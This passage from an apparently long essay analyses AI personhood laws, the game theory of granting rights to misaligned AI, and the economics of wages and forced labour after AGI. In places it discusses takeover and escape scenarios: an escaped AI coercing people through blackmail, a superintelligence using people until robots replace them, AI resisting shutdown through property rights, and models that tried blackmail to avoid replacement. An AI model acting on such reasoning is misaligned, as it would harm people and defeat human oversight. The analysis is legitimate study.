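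The sponsors' main worry is often that owners will use AI personhood to avoid liability. Cody Maynard, who proposed Oklahoma's bill, thinks an AI system should have no more rights than a hammer, and told Public Radio Tulsa that companies must not be able to blame it for accidents (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). The Institute for Family Studies (2026) warns that personhood would protect AI companies from lawsuits and entrench their political power. Giella reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026) that a New Jersey bill, still in committee, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care.

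A law that only declares AI is not a person does little to stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in that method is the company. One of the Missouri bills goes further. It would bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's manager or director, and make the owner or user responsible for any harm, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). Even that bill might not keep out a company formed in Delaware.

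### Rights in exchange for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that denying AI systems the right to own money and make contracts is dangerous. They consider future systems that are as capable as people, can plan for the long term and are misaligned. If such a system can own nothing and its owners can switch it off or retrain it at will, it has little to lose by fighting them, and people who know this have a reason to strike first.

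The following numbers are invented, but they have the structure of the argument. People's result comes first in each cell:

| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 4 instead of 3 by attacking if the other side doesn't attack, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had attacked.

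Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them, to give humans and AI systems less reason to fight. They argue that protection from cruelty alone would not be enough, because it gives the two sides nothing to trade. At present an owner can take an AI system's work and break any promise to pay for it, so the system has no reason to rely on being paid. With enforceable contracts, the two sides could make many small deals, and they would lose all future deals if they went to war.

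Suppose trade adds an amount *t* to each side's result when both keep the peace, and each side thinks the other will keep it with probability *p*. Keeping the peace is then worth *p*(3 + *t*) on average, and attacking is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*). Peace is better when

*p* × *t* > 1

If trade is worth 2, each side must think the other more likely than not to keep the peace. If it is worth 10, a 10% chance that the other will keep the peace is enough. Even then, a side that is certain the other will attack should attack too, so rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

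The argument is weakest where people have little to sell. If machines can do everything people do at lower cost, *t* shrinks for the machines, and they have less reason to keep the peace. A much stronger AI system might also gain far more than 4 by attacking. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that such a system would have another reason to keep the bargain, because AI systems would want legal protection from one another. But they could set up rules among themselves that leave people out.

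Both sides must also believe the rights will last. Delaware's draft lets the legislature repeal the whole scheme at any time, which is sensible for an experiment but would give an AI system little reason to rely on it. *Against Coercion* instead proposes that AI systems own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers they need, with rights as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. Such a law would give a misaligned system protection from being switched off, which it would otherwise have to win for itself. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that an AI system could have rights and still be subject to temporary shutdown, because courts already balance one person's rights against another's and pausing a system need not do it lasting harm. This is more promising, provided that people can pause the system first and argue in court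 afterwards.

Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any rights for AI, including companies run only by machines, would lead step by step to people losing power, and they want a natural person in control of every AI system. Property rights could have that effect without any violence. Suppose companies that belong to machines start with 1% of the world's wealth and grow by 15% a year, while everybody else's wealth grows by 5%. After about 50 years, the machines would own half of the world's wealth. A company with no members has no shareholders to pay, so it can keep its profits. Ordinary companies can also last for centuries, but they pay profits to shareholders, who spend the money or divide it among their heirs when they die.

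The AI systems might not get rich from wages, though. Anyone who can run a copy of the same system can offer its work for slightly more than the cost of the computing, so competition would push wages down towards that cost. Much of the profit would then go to whoever owned the computers. Those owners would still be people under Delaware's draft, but would increasingly be AI systems under *Against Coercion*'s proposal.

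## Whether machines would need human labour

Luna hired staff for Andon Market because the shop needed people to do physical work. If a reliable robot had cost less than a shop assistant, Luna would have had little reason to advertise for people. The same applies to any AI system that might put people to work, and to its owner. People can be worse than machines at everything and still be worth hiring, but the value of their work depends on how cheaply a machine could do it.

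### Why a worse worker can still be worth hiring

Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend an hour on research or on assembly:

| | Research in an hour | Assembly in an hour | Research given up per unit of assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI system** | 100 units | 20 units | 5 units |
| **Person** | 1 unit | 2 units | 0.5 units |

The AI system is better at both research and assembly. But it gives up five units of research for each unit of assembly it produces, while the person gives up only half a unit. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in assembly.

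A hypothetical firm has one AI system and ten people, and needs 20 units of assembly within the hour. If the AI system does the assembly and the people do research, the firm gets 10 units of research. If they swap tasks, it gets 100. The AI system and the people could also trade, and both would gain if a unit of assembly were exchanged for between half a unit and five units of research.

The idea of comparative advantage goes back to the economist David Ricardo in 1817. Econlib illustrates it with a master weaver in Lancashire who could do everything his apprentice did in half the time, but never wound the bobbins because winding took time away from the loom. An AI system doesn't face the same limit on its hours as the master did, because anyone with enough computers can run another copy of it.

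The value of the person's work therefore depends on what an AI hour costs. If anyone can rent as many AI hours as they like at $1 each, 20 units of assembly cost $1. The person makes two units an hour, so nobody will pay more than $0.10 for that hour. Now suppose there aren't enough chips to go round, and each AI hour is worth $100 because of the research it could produce. Using one for assembly then costs $5 a unit, and the person's hour is worth up to $10. In general:

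highest wage = price of an AI hour × (person's output per hour ÷ AI system's output per hour)

This ceiling is the person's replacement cost, or what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. In a ten-hour day the person could earn at most $1 in the first case and $100 in the second, despite having the same skills and comparative advantage in both. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, the theory can be used to work out who should do which task to get the most done, but not what anyone will earn.

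### The dispute about wages

People who expect well-paid work to survive usually have something like the second case in mind. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith claims only that such work could survive however good AI gets. Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic. He argues that AI systems won't replace people at the same rate in every job. One system might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, so it would be profitable to leave some of the economics to people. He also expects better tools to make people more productive, and the owners of AI systems to spend part of their gains on human work. But he accepts that comparative advantage by itself doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on.

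Matthew Barnett expects the first case to win out eventually. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work. He puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to stay alive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. His argument starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

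output = A × L^a × K^b

A stands for technology, L for the number of workers, and K for capital such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker would add, and that amount shrinks as L grows. AGI would in effect add an enormous number of workers.

The exponents here are illustrative, with a = 0.6 for labour and b = 0.4 for capital. If AI makes the workforce ten times larger and capital stays the same, wages fall by about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages recover completely. They can still fall if output also depends on land, which no investment can increase. With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a tenfold increase in both workers and capital lowers wages by about 21%, and a thousandfold increase in both halves them.

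Better technology can more than make up for this. Barnett thinks it may do so for many years but doubts it can do so forever, because even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, starvation limited how far wages could fall, because workers became scarce when too many of them died. If machines can take their places, that limit disappears, and wages can fall to the cost of running the machines.

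Barnett's probabilities are guesses, and his equation assumes that an AI system is worth the same number of people in every job. Tabarrok rightly disputes that assumption, but wages could still be very low without it. The AI system in the table is worth 100 people in research and only ten in assembly, yet the person's wage still can't exceed ten cents an hour when an AI hour costs a dollar. A lasting shortage of AI hours, or of machines to do the physical part of the work, would keep wages up.

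Econlib argues that computing can't keep getting cheaper for long. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but shrinking today's transistors to the width of an atom would give only another 140-fold improvement. This isn't very convincing, because the 140-fold figure compares only widths, and a flat chip could fit more transistors along both its length and its width. Transistors also hardly shrank between 2022 and 2024, so most of the 280-fold fall must have come from elsewhere, such as better software.

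### What happened to horses

According to *You are not a horse* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht in Economic Forces, the number of horses in the United States grew alongside the railways, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. Then tractors and cars arrived, and by 1960 only about 3 million farm horses and mules were left.

Horses must still have had a comparative advantage in something, but this didn't save them. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Ricardo's arithmetic is based on the assumption that all the workers stay alive, and a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it needs to live.

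Albrecht thinks the comparison with people fails because people spend money on one another's work. If AI makes accounting cheaper, the customers have money left over, and some of it will go to restaurants, therapists or roofers. He takes the fate of horses to mean that nothing anybody buys involves any human labour at any stage, and finds this very unlikely. Suppose machines take over 85% of the economy. If people spend the other 15% on things like elder care and live performance, and 30% of that money pays for human labour, then workers still get

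0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of all income

By this standard, though, horses were not fully replaced either, since people still pay for riding lessons. A labour share of 4.5% would also be a drastic change. If workers get about 60% of income now, the economy would have to grow to about 13 times its current size to keep their total pay the same.

Albrecht's evidence about what people buy is stronger. As Americans got richer, they shifted their spending from goods to services, where more of each dollar goes to workers. Research he cites attributes over three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. In one experiment, exclusivity raised the value of an artwork by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. He also gives a good counterargument from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing things that compete for the same money. Original Coca-Cola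 once had half the soft drinks market and now has under a fifth, although plenty of people still like it.

A preference for human work keeps people in work only if the buyers are human and have money. A rich owner may want a human nurse or pianist, but an AI system would have no such preference unless training had given it one. These jobs are therefore more likely to survive if owners control the AI systems than if the systems take control.

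### Wages tied to the cost of computing

The replacement-cost ceiling also appears in a general model of the economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers, together with the machines they control, will eventually be able to do every kind of work, and that the supply of computing power, or compute, will grow without limit. He writes the amount of any kind of work that gets done as

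work = human labour + compute ÷ α

where α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour. For a task that computers can't do at all, α is infinite.

Restrepo distinguishes work that must expand if the economy is to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, from work that needn't, such as hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics. He calls the first kind bottleneck work and proves that machines eventually do all of it, though people may work alongside them. In the long run, someone in a bottleneck job earns

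wage = value of a unit of compute × α

where α is the figure for the most compute-intensive task that person can do. People who do work that machines have left alone earn less than this formula gives, because otherwise it would pay to bring in the machines.

Restrepo argues that machines would eventually do every kind of essential work, because compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. Comparative advantage seems to suggest that machines would leave some of this work to people for good. But if only people grew food, food production would fall behind the rest of the economy and food would become extremely expensive. Using machines to grow food too would then be profitable, even if they were much better at something else.

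Wages stay above zero in this model because a person who does a job frees some compute for another use, but they stop rising with the economy. By the estimates Restrepo uses, a human brain may perform up to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains would perform fewer than 10^28. He cites an estimate that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero, and nearly all income goes to the computers' owners.

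Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could form an AI-free zone, produce things the old way, and raise total output. Individual workers could still earn less. The proof also assumes that the zone can get the land and energy it needs, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them. Barnett's prediction depends on this competition, in which machines bid up the price of farmland until workers starve.

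How quickly automation affects people depends on whether it is limited by compute or by software. If compute is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful but the software is lacking, people's wages can drop suddenly when a new program can do their last remaining task.

### Why wages might rise before they fall

Automation could be good for workers for quite a long time. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks that complement one another and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. A builder who uses software for permits, orders and accounts can spend more of the day building, and so produces more per hour. But as machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain.

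Their formula shows both effects. The figures below are based on ten times as much capital as labour and the same degree of complementarity between tasks as in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Output and the wage both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **50%** | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| **70%** | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| **80%** | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| **90%** | 11.0 | 1.2 |
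| **100%** | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The wage more than quadruples and then falls back to where it began, although output never falls. The wage drops well before machines can do everything. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that AI won't eventually push them down.

The table keeps the amount of capital fixed. In reality, people would build more machines and factories, which would make labour scarcer again, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. They simulate four outcomes:

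- If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise for ever.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up.
- If machines need only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse, but start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

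The model also allows for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priests and judges, and enough of these could keep wages growing. A fixed supply of a resource such as minerals has the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh add one to the slow first scenario, wages peak after about ten years and then fall. These dates follow from assumptions about how fast automation proceeds and aren't forecasts, but the rise and fall in wages doesn't depend on them.

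### Good thinking and clumsy hands

The tasks that are difficult for machines could well be physical. Computers are good at much of what people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at things people do without thinking, such as picking up a cup. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) modifies Restrepo's model so that physical work takes much more compute to automate than thinking. If machines can never do some essential physical task, the share of income going to workers doesn't fall to zero. In the paper's main case, thinking and physical work each earn a fixed share of income, so workers would keep the physical share permanently. In a numerical example where machines can eventually do both, each kind of work earns half of all income, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour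 of thinking. If compute grows by 22% a year, machines can take over the thinking after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92.

The 80-year gap depends heavily on the growth rate. If compute doubled every year, the physical work would last only about 27 years. "Never" is also a strong assumption, since human bodies are made of ordinary matter and already do these tasks. Bara's example is more useful as a description of a period when machines can plan almost anything but still need people to carry out the plans.

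In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical production to grow in three stages: AI-directed human labour, robot factories that build more robot factories, and machines that build things at the scale of atoms. The first stage could start early because it needs only better thinking, which AI could supply. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI system would watch them work and tell them how to do it better. It would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Many people who had lost office jobs would take up manual work.

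Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced the workers:

| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Average workers perform like the best** | 1.5 to 2 | Studies of differences between workers in the same firm |
| **Average firms perform like the best** | About 3 | Studies of differences between firms |
| **Office workers move to manual work** | 2 | A rough guess |

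Multiplying these together gives 9 to 12, but the range across the underlying studies is wider. The two studies of workers suggest multipliers of 1.6 and 1.9, and the three studies of firms suggest multipliers from 1.7 to 3.7. Combining these with the extra workers gives about 5 to 14.

Even that range is probably too high. Some firms do better because they have better workers, so multiplying the first two figures counts part of the gain twice. The best workers may also be stronger or more dexterous, which advice through an earpiece can't change. And twice as many workers would need more tools and materials. But an AI system might find methods that no human manager has tried, which Davidson and Hadshar give as a reason to round up. A gain of three or four times seems easier to defend than ten, and it would still give an AI system or its owner a strong reason to want people's manual labour.

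It is less clear that the workers would benefit. Davidson and Hadshar think pay for manual work might rise, but many former office workers moving into it could prevent that. Detailed instructions would also make workers more interchangeable, which would weaken their bargaining power over pay. Davidson and Hadshar warn that the higher output might mean less freedom.

Machines have already been used to check human work that they could not yet do themselves. Hyundai opened a factory in Singapore in 2023 where robots do about half of the tasks. *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that robot dogs there followed the human workers and recorded their work, while software compared the recordings with a standard and raised an alarm when somebody made a mistake.

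### Robots at the end of 2026

Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. But most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). Tesla has started producing its Optimus robot but is keeping this year's machines for its own tests, and Elon Musk still calls reliability a central obstacle, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*.

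The humanoid robots that work in factories mostly move parts. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure 02 robot spent 11 months placing metal parts in welding fixtures and helped build more than 30,000 cars. Its successor arrived in June and sorts mixed components onto trolleys. Vedomosti describes most such projects as tests and notes that a specialised welding robot is cheaper and more reliable than several humanoid welders, so humanoids are mainly useful for filling gaps in factories built for people.

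City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes humanoid robots at a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings. A robot there takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The robots couldn't grip the parts steadily at first and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. After a year, roughly a dozen of them had handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. At 15 seconds a part, one skilled worker would load that many in about 250 hours, or a little over six 40-hour weeks. According to the article's forecast, humanoids will be unable to do harder car-making jobs, such as fitting wiring, for at least another eight years.

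A robot doesn't have to be as fast as a person to hold down wages. Suppose it works 4,000 hours a year for three years but takes two and a half times as long as a person to do the same work. If it costs $100,000, the price Davidson and Hadshar assume for a humanoid, replacing an hour of human work costs about $21. That is within the $13 to $26 an hour that they say American labourers earn. If it costs $16,000, the starting price of the Unitree G1, the cost falls to about $3.30 an hour. These figures leave out electricity, repairs and engineers' time, and the lower one assumes that a $16,000 robot could do the job. But they suggest that manual workers are protected more by the number of jobs robots still can't do than by the price of robots.

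Companies are trying to shorten the list of tasks that need human labour. Vedomosti reports that Samsung plans to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines and AI agents supervising them. Robotic arms in a Shanghai factory already install memory cards in servers, according to City News Service. This is a small job, but it is part of the supply chain that AI systems depend on.

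For now, every stage of that supply chain depends on people, who mine the metals, build the power stations, repair the chip factories and drive the lorries. An AI system that lost their cooperation would eventually stop running, however intelligent it was. Forethought estimates that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been built by 2025. Getting from 100,000 to a billion would take a little over 13 doublings. The world's total number of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double, and at that rate 13 doublings would take about 80 years. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might be able to double every year once AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies, which would cut this to about 13 years.

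An AI system whose only goal was to keep itself running would have to replace the people who supply its chips, electricity and spare parts, but not hairdressers or primary school teachers. That wouldn't take a billion robots, so the system could stop depending on people well before most of them had lost their jobs to machines.

### Servants, ants and something cheaper

Stock expects a superintelligence to keep people because they are cheap and useful. In his story, it has them mine rare earths, a job too messy for robots, and lets them believe this was their own idea. But he also describes how such a system could get rid of people. It would first spend a century working with them to build intelligent robots that can run factories and do everything else people do, and then switch itself off until most people had starved. The two stories fit together as stages of one, in which the system keeps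 people until robots can do all their work.

Grace has a better argument that weak creatures can be useful to strong ones. She is answering the common claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of jobs worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. A colony of a million eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and it could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for perhaps $5 a day. We don't hire ants because we can't explain the job to them, but an AI system could explain a job to a person.

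Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reply in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that a superintelligence would replace even useful people, because people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem and it would build something better. For example, a person and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone. Yudkowsky makes the same point about prices. A billionaire will pay $77 for a biscuit only if it would give him $77 worth of pleasure and he has no way to get one for less.

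This is the replacement-cost ceiling again, and it is a strong argument about the distant future but a less persuasive one about the years before then. Chess has no physical part, but an AI system would need somebody to build mining machines before it could replace its human miners. Grace concedes that AI may eventually do everything people can do, but points out that this needn't happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful. If AI becomes powerful first, Bales's Goldilocks zone will exist until AI can also do everything people can do.

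An escaped AI system might need people more than its owner did. It couldn't order thousands of robots without somebody noticing, and it might have only a few stolen computers, so its own working time would be scarce. This is the case in the assembly example where an hour of a person's work is worth $10 instead of ten cents. But while it was in this position, the system would also be short of money and easy to shut down, so it would find it hard to force anyone to work.

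A person's work is worth no more to a machine or an owner than it would cost to replace, and the person may not be paid for it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that trade isn't guaranteed to benefit both sides if the stronger one can use force instead.

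## When forcing people to work pays

Anyone who forces people to work has to pay for guards and locks, and ends up with unwilling workers. Hiring people may therefore be cheaper, even for someone with the power to force them. Economists have studied this choice mainly to explain slavery and serfdom, but their reasoning applies whether the employer is a landowner, a company or an AI system.

### Scarce workers and free land

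Russian peasants were free before 1550, and a hundred years later they were serfs. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Domar explained the change by a shortage of workers. Where good land is plentiful, a peasant can start his own farm, so a landowner has to pay him at least what he would earn there, which leaves the landowner with almost nothing. Even if the government gives all the land to a few owners, they will compete for workers and bid up wages. They can live off other people's work only if the government also stops the peasants from leaving. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three.

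In Russia, Moscow was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers in land because taxes didn't bring in enough money. After Moscow conquered the Volga valley, peasants left the central estates for the better soil there. The soldiers pressed the government for help, and it gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

Domar also asked when owners would save money by freeing their slaves. Suppose a free worker produces $20 worth of goods a day and earns $15, while a forced worker produces $14 worth and costs $5 to feed and guard. The owner makes $9 a day from the forced worker and only $5 from the free one. But if the free wage falls to $7, the owner makes $13 from the free worker, and forced labor no longer pays. Domar therefore thought slavery was most certain to end in a poor, crowded country where wages had fallen to bare subsistence, because owning people there "becomes pointless".

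The Black Death is the obvious objection to Domar's hypothesis. It made workers scarce all over Europe after 1348, yet serfdom did not return in England. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little use here and offered a political explanation instead. He suggested that landowners who had lost many peasants wanted the survivors to be free to move, while those who had lost few wanted to keep theirs, so they couldn't unite. The historian Michael Postan had argued that scarcity helps workers, because serfs could leave for vacant farms or workshops in town. Robert Brenner later pointed out that serfdom weakened in some countries after the plague and intensified in others, and concluded that class struggle decided the outcome. According to *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021), most economic historians came to reject Domar's idea.

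### How much force an employer would choose

Scarcity can in fact do both. It makes each worker more valuable to the employer, which is a reason to use force, but it also gives workers better places to run to. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, put both effects into one model, which works as follows:

1. The employer chooses an amount of coercion, *g*, and offers the worker a wage for success and a punishment for failure. Coercion can mean armed guards, confiscated identity papers or a friendly court. It costs η × χ(*g*), where χ rises ever more steeply and η reflects how expensive coercion is in that time and place.
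2. The worker accepts or refuses. A worker who refuses suffers harm *g* on the way out and then gets the outside option *u*, so refusing is worth *u* − *g*.
3. A worker who accepts chooses an effort *a* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the job succeeds. Effort costs the worker *c*(*a*).

The employer can see whether the job succeeded but not how hard the worker tried, so the wage and the punishment have to make the desired effort worthwhile for the worker. The whole offer also has to be just good enough that the worker doesn't refuse, which leaves the worker with *u* − *g* even after accepting.

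One more unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. The employer pays that wage with probability *a*, so the saving is *a* on average. The best amount of coercion is where the saving equals the cost of the last unit:

χ′(*g*) = *a* / η

Employers who want more effort therefore use more coercion, because hard workers succeed more often and would earn more without coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion rises with the value of the output, and falls when coercion becomes more expensive or workers' outside options improve. Workers with better outside options are more expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort from them and gains less from threats. This result is surprising, since one might expect employers to threaten these workers most.

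The following example keeps effort at 0.5, with *c*(*a*) = −ln(1 − *a*) − *a*, χ(*g*) = *g*²/2 and an outside option of 0.5. The condition above becomes *g* = 0.5/η, and the wage for success is

(1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *u* − *g* = 1.19 − *g*

| | No coercion | η = 1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coercion** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Wage for success** | 1.19 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| **Result of failure** | Wage of 0.19 | Punishment of 0.31 | Punishment of 0.81 |
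| **Employer's average cost** | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| **Worker's welfare** | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

When the cost of coercion halves, the employer uses twice as much of it and the wage falls by almost three quarters. Compared with no coercion, the employer saves 0.35 at this lower cost, while the worker loses 1. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that, in general, the worker loses more than the employer saves, so coercion always makes society worse off if everyone's welfare counts equally, even though forced workers try harder.

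The model also offers an explanation for why serfdom weakened in western Europe after the Black Death but strengthened in the east. In the west, growing towns gave runaway serfs somewhere to go, so the labor shortage mostly improved what they could get by leaving. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western demand for its grain kept up the value of what serfs produced.

### Plagues, cotton and sugar

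Historical records let researchers test these effects separately. The best evidence on labor scarcity comes from Estonia, where three plagues between 1605 and 1712 killed a much larger share of the population in some places than in others. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, compared the deaths with thousands of records of the work serfs owed. Landlords demanded more work where more people had died, especially where serfs had few alternatives. Domar would have predicted this for a country where German-speaking landlords controlled access to the towns and helped one another catch runaways.

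Bohemia had no comparable plague, but its villages differed widely in how much land they had per household. Klein and colleagues found in records from 1757 that landlords took more forced labour where land was plentiful and workers were scarce. They describe the effect as neither huge nor trivial. Comparing villages within one country keeps the laws the same, unlike comparing England with Russia.

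Forced labor grew in Egypt when cotton became more valuable. The American Civil War cut off the supply of American cotton, and Egypt quadrupled its own production between 1861 and 1865. Saleh (2024), in *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor*, counted slaves in two Egyptian censuses and found that their number in the countryside rose from 39,762 in 1848 to 144,592 in 1868. Owners of the largest estates also used the state's power to force more local people to work for them. That left fewer workers for smaller landowners to hire, so they bought more slaves.

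The evidence on outside options comes from 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies, where planters could still have people jailed after emancipation in 1838. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2020), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, found that where it became easier for smallholders to avoid the plantations, fewer people went to prison and wages rose. According to UCLA Anderson Review, wages had risen 38% more by 1913 in Grenada, where many people had turned to cocoa and other crops, than in Barbados, where sugar planters stayed dominant.

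These studies support the direction of the effects the model predicts quite well, but they all cover places where the law largely favoured employers. We therefore can't use them to estimate how much coercion to expect where forced labour is a crime.

### What AI could change

Acemoglu and Wolitzky were writing about landlords and mine owners, so applying their model to AI is an inference. AI could change all three factors. Employers already use software to watch their staff, and a system that could follow thousands of cameras at once would replace many guards, making force cheaper (a lower η). If AI takes over jobs, people who refuse an offer have less to fall back on (a lower *u*). And if machines can do the same work, human output is worth less to an employer, who then has less reason to use force.

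The next table uses the same formulas but lets the employer choose the effort too. A success is worth 1.69 at the start, because at that value the employer would choose an effort of 0.5.

| | Effort | Coercion | Worker's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| **Coercion costs half as much** | 0.60 | 1.19 | −0.69 |
| **Outside option falls from 0.5 to 0.4** | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
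| **Value of a success falls from 1.69 to 1.30** | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| **All three changes together** | 0.55 | 1.09 | −0.69 |

The worker is slightly better off when the work is worth less, because the employer threatens less. With all three changes together, the lower cost of coercion raises coercion much more than the drop in value reduces it. Coercion would return to 0.5 only if the value of a success fell to about 0.52, less than a third of its original value. The employer's profit would then be about 0.02, so almost any spending on housing or food for the workers would make the arrangement unprofitable. These sizes depend on invented numbers, but they suggest that coercion could stay high for a long time and then end fairly suddenly.

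AI won't necessarily lower the value of human work at first. Domar noted that the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, made American slavery much more profitable, while a switch to sheep farming, which needs few people, may have helped to free English serfs. AI that tells manual workers what to do, as Davidson and Hadshar imagine, would resemble the gin by making each worker more productive. Reliable robots would reduce the need for workers, as sheep farming did. The danger would then be greatest while machines are good at directing and guarding people but still poor at replacing them.

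Better surveillance could also remove a protection workers have had. In the model, good outside options reduce coercion only because the employer can't see effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that if employers could dictate effort, the amount of coercion would no longer depend on outside options or on the value of the output. Workers with good alternatives would still be better off than those without, but their employers would threaten them just as much. Surveillance might also widen the range of forced work. Bohemian landlords used serfs mainly for unskilled tasks that were easy to check, and paid people for work that needed care. An AI system that could judge careful work as it happened would give employers less reason to pay for it.

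Domar's argument about wages implies that if AI leaves millions of people willing to work for very little, an employer can hire them rather than force them. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, desperate workers face more coercion, but only if their output keeps its value. In the crowded country Domar describes, it doesn't, because one more worker adds little to the harvest. Mass unemployment could therefore lead either to more force or to hiring at very low wages, depending on whether the employer still badly needs the work.

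Owners and machines would also differ in how easily they could coerce people. A government that controls the police can compel people fairly easily, and an owner with friends in that government may benefit too. An AI system that had escaped its owner would have no prisons or courts to back it, and would need human guards whom it had to pay or threaten. Blackmail might be its easiest tool, since it requires only information and a way to send it. Several models tried blackmail in Anthropic's simulated company, though to avoid being replaced rather than to make anyone work.

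### Forced labour at a computer

Forced office work already exists alongside cheap AI in the online scam centres of South-East Asia. Recruiters advertise ordinary jobs, and when people arrive, their captors lock them in, take their passports and phones and watch them constantly (UN News, 2026). The victims come from more than 80 countries. ICAT's *Forced into Crime* (2026), a statement by a group of international agencies, estimates that there are hundreds of thousands of victims and notes that many are educated and good with computers.

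The arrangement looks a lot like Acemoglu and Wolitzky's contract. Castanet's *Scam centers in southeast Asia are on the rise despite crackdowns* reports that managers beat workers who don't perform, and shifts often last 12 to 16 hours. But workers also receive some pay, and *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia’s scam centers* (Hansen, 2026) calls the system "paid but forced labor". Confiscating a passport costs almost nothing and makes leaving much harder. Some staff came willingly, so the operators evidently use both hiring and force.

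For now, AI seems to be making each captive in the scam centres more productive and new captives easier to recruit. Officials at Interpol, the international police organisation, told The Straits Times (*AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims*) that AI lets the centres reach more targets at low cost and produce convincing job advertisements within seconds. AI translation also lets a worker cheat people whose language he doesn't speak. In the model, these changes would go with more coercion. But language models can also write scam messages, which could reduce the number of captives the operators need, and it is unclear whether that number has risen or fallen as a result of AI. The operators are human criminals using AI as a tool, so this is a case of owner control.

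### A superintelligence that wants what people have

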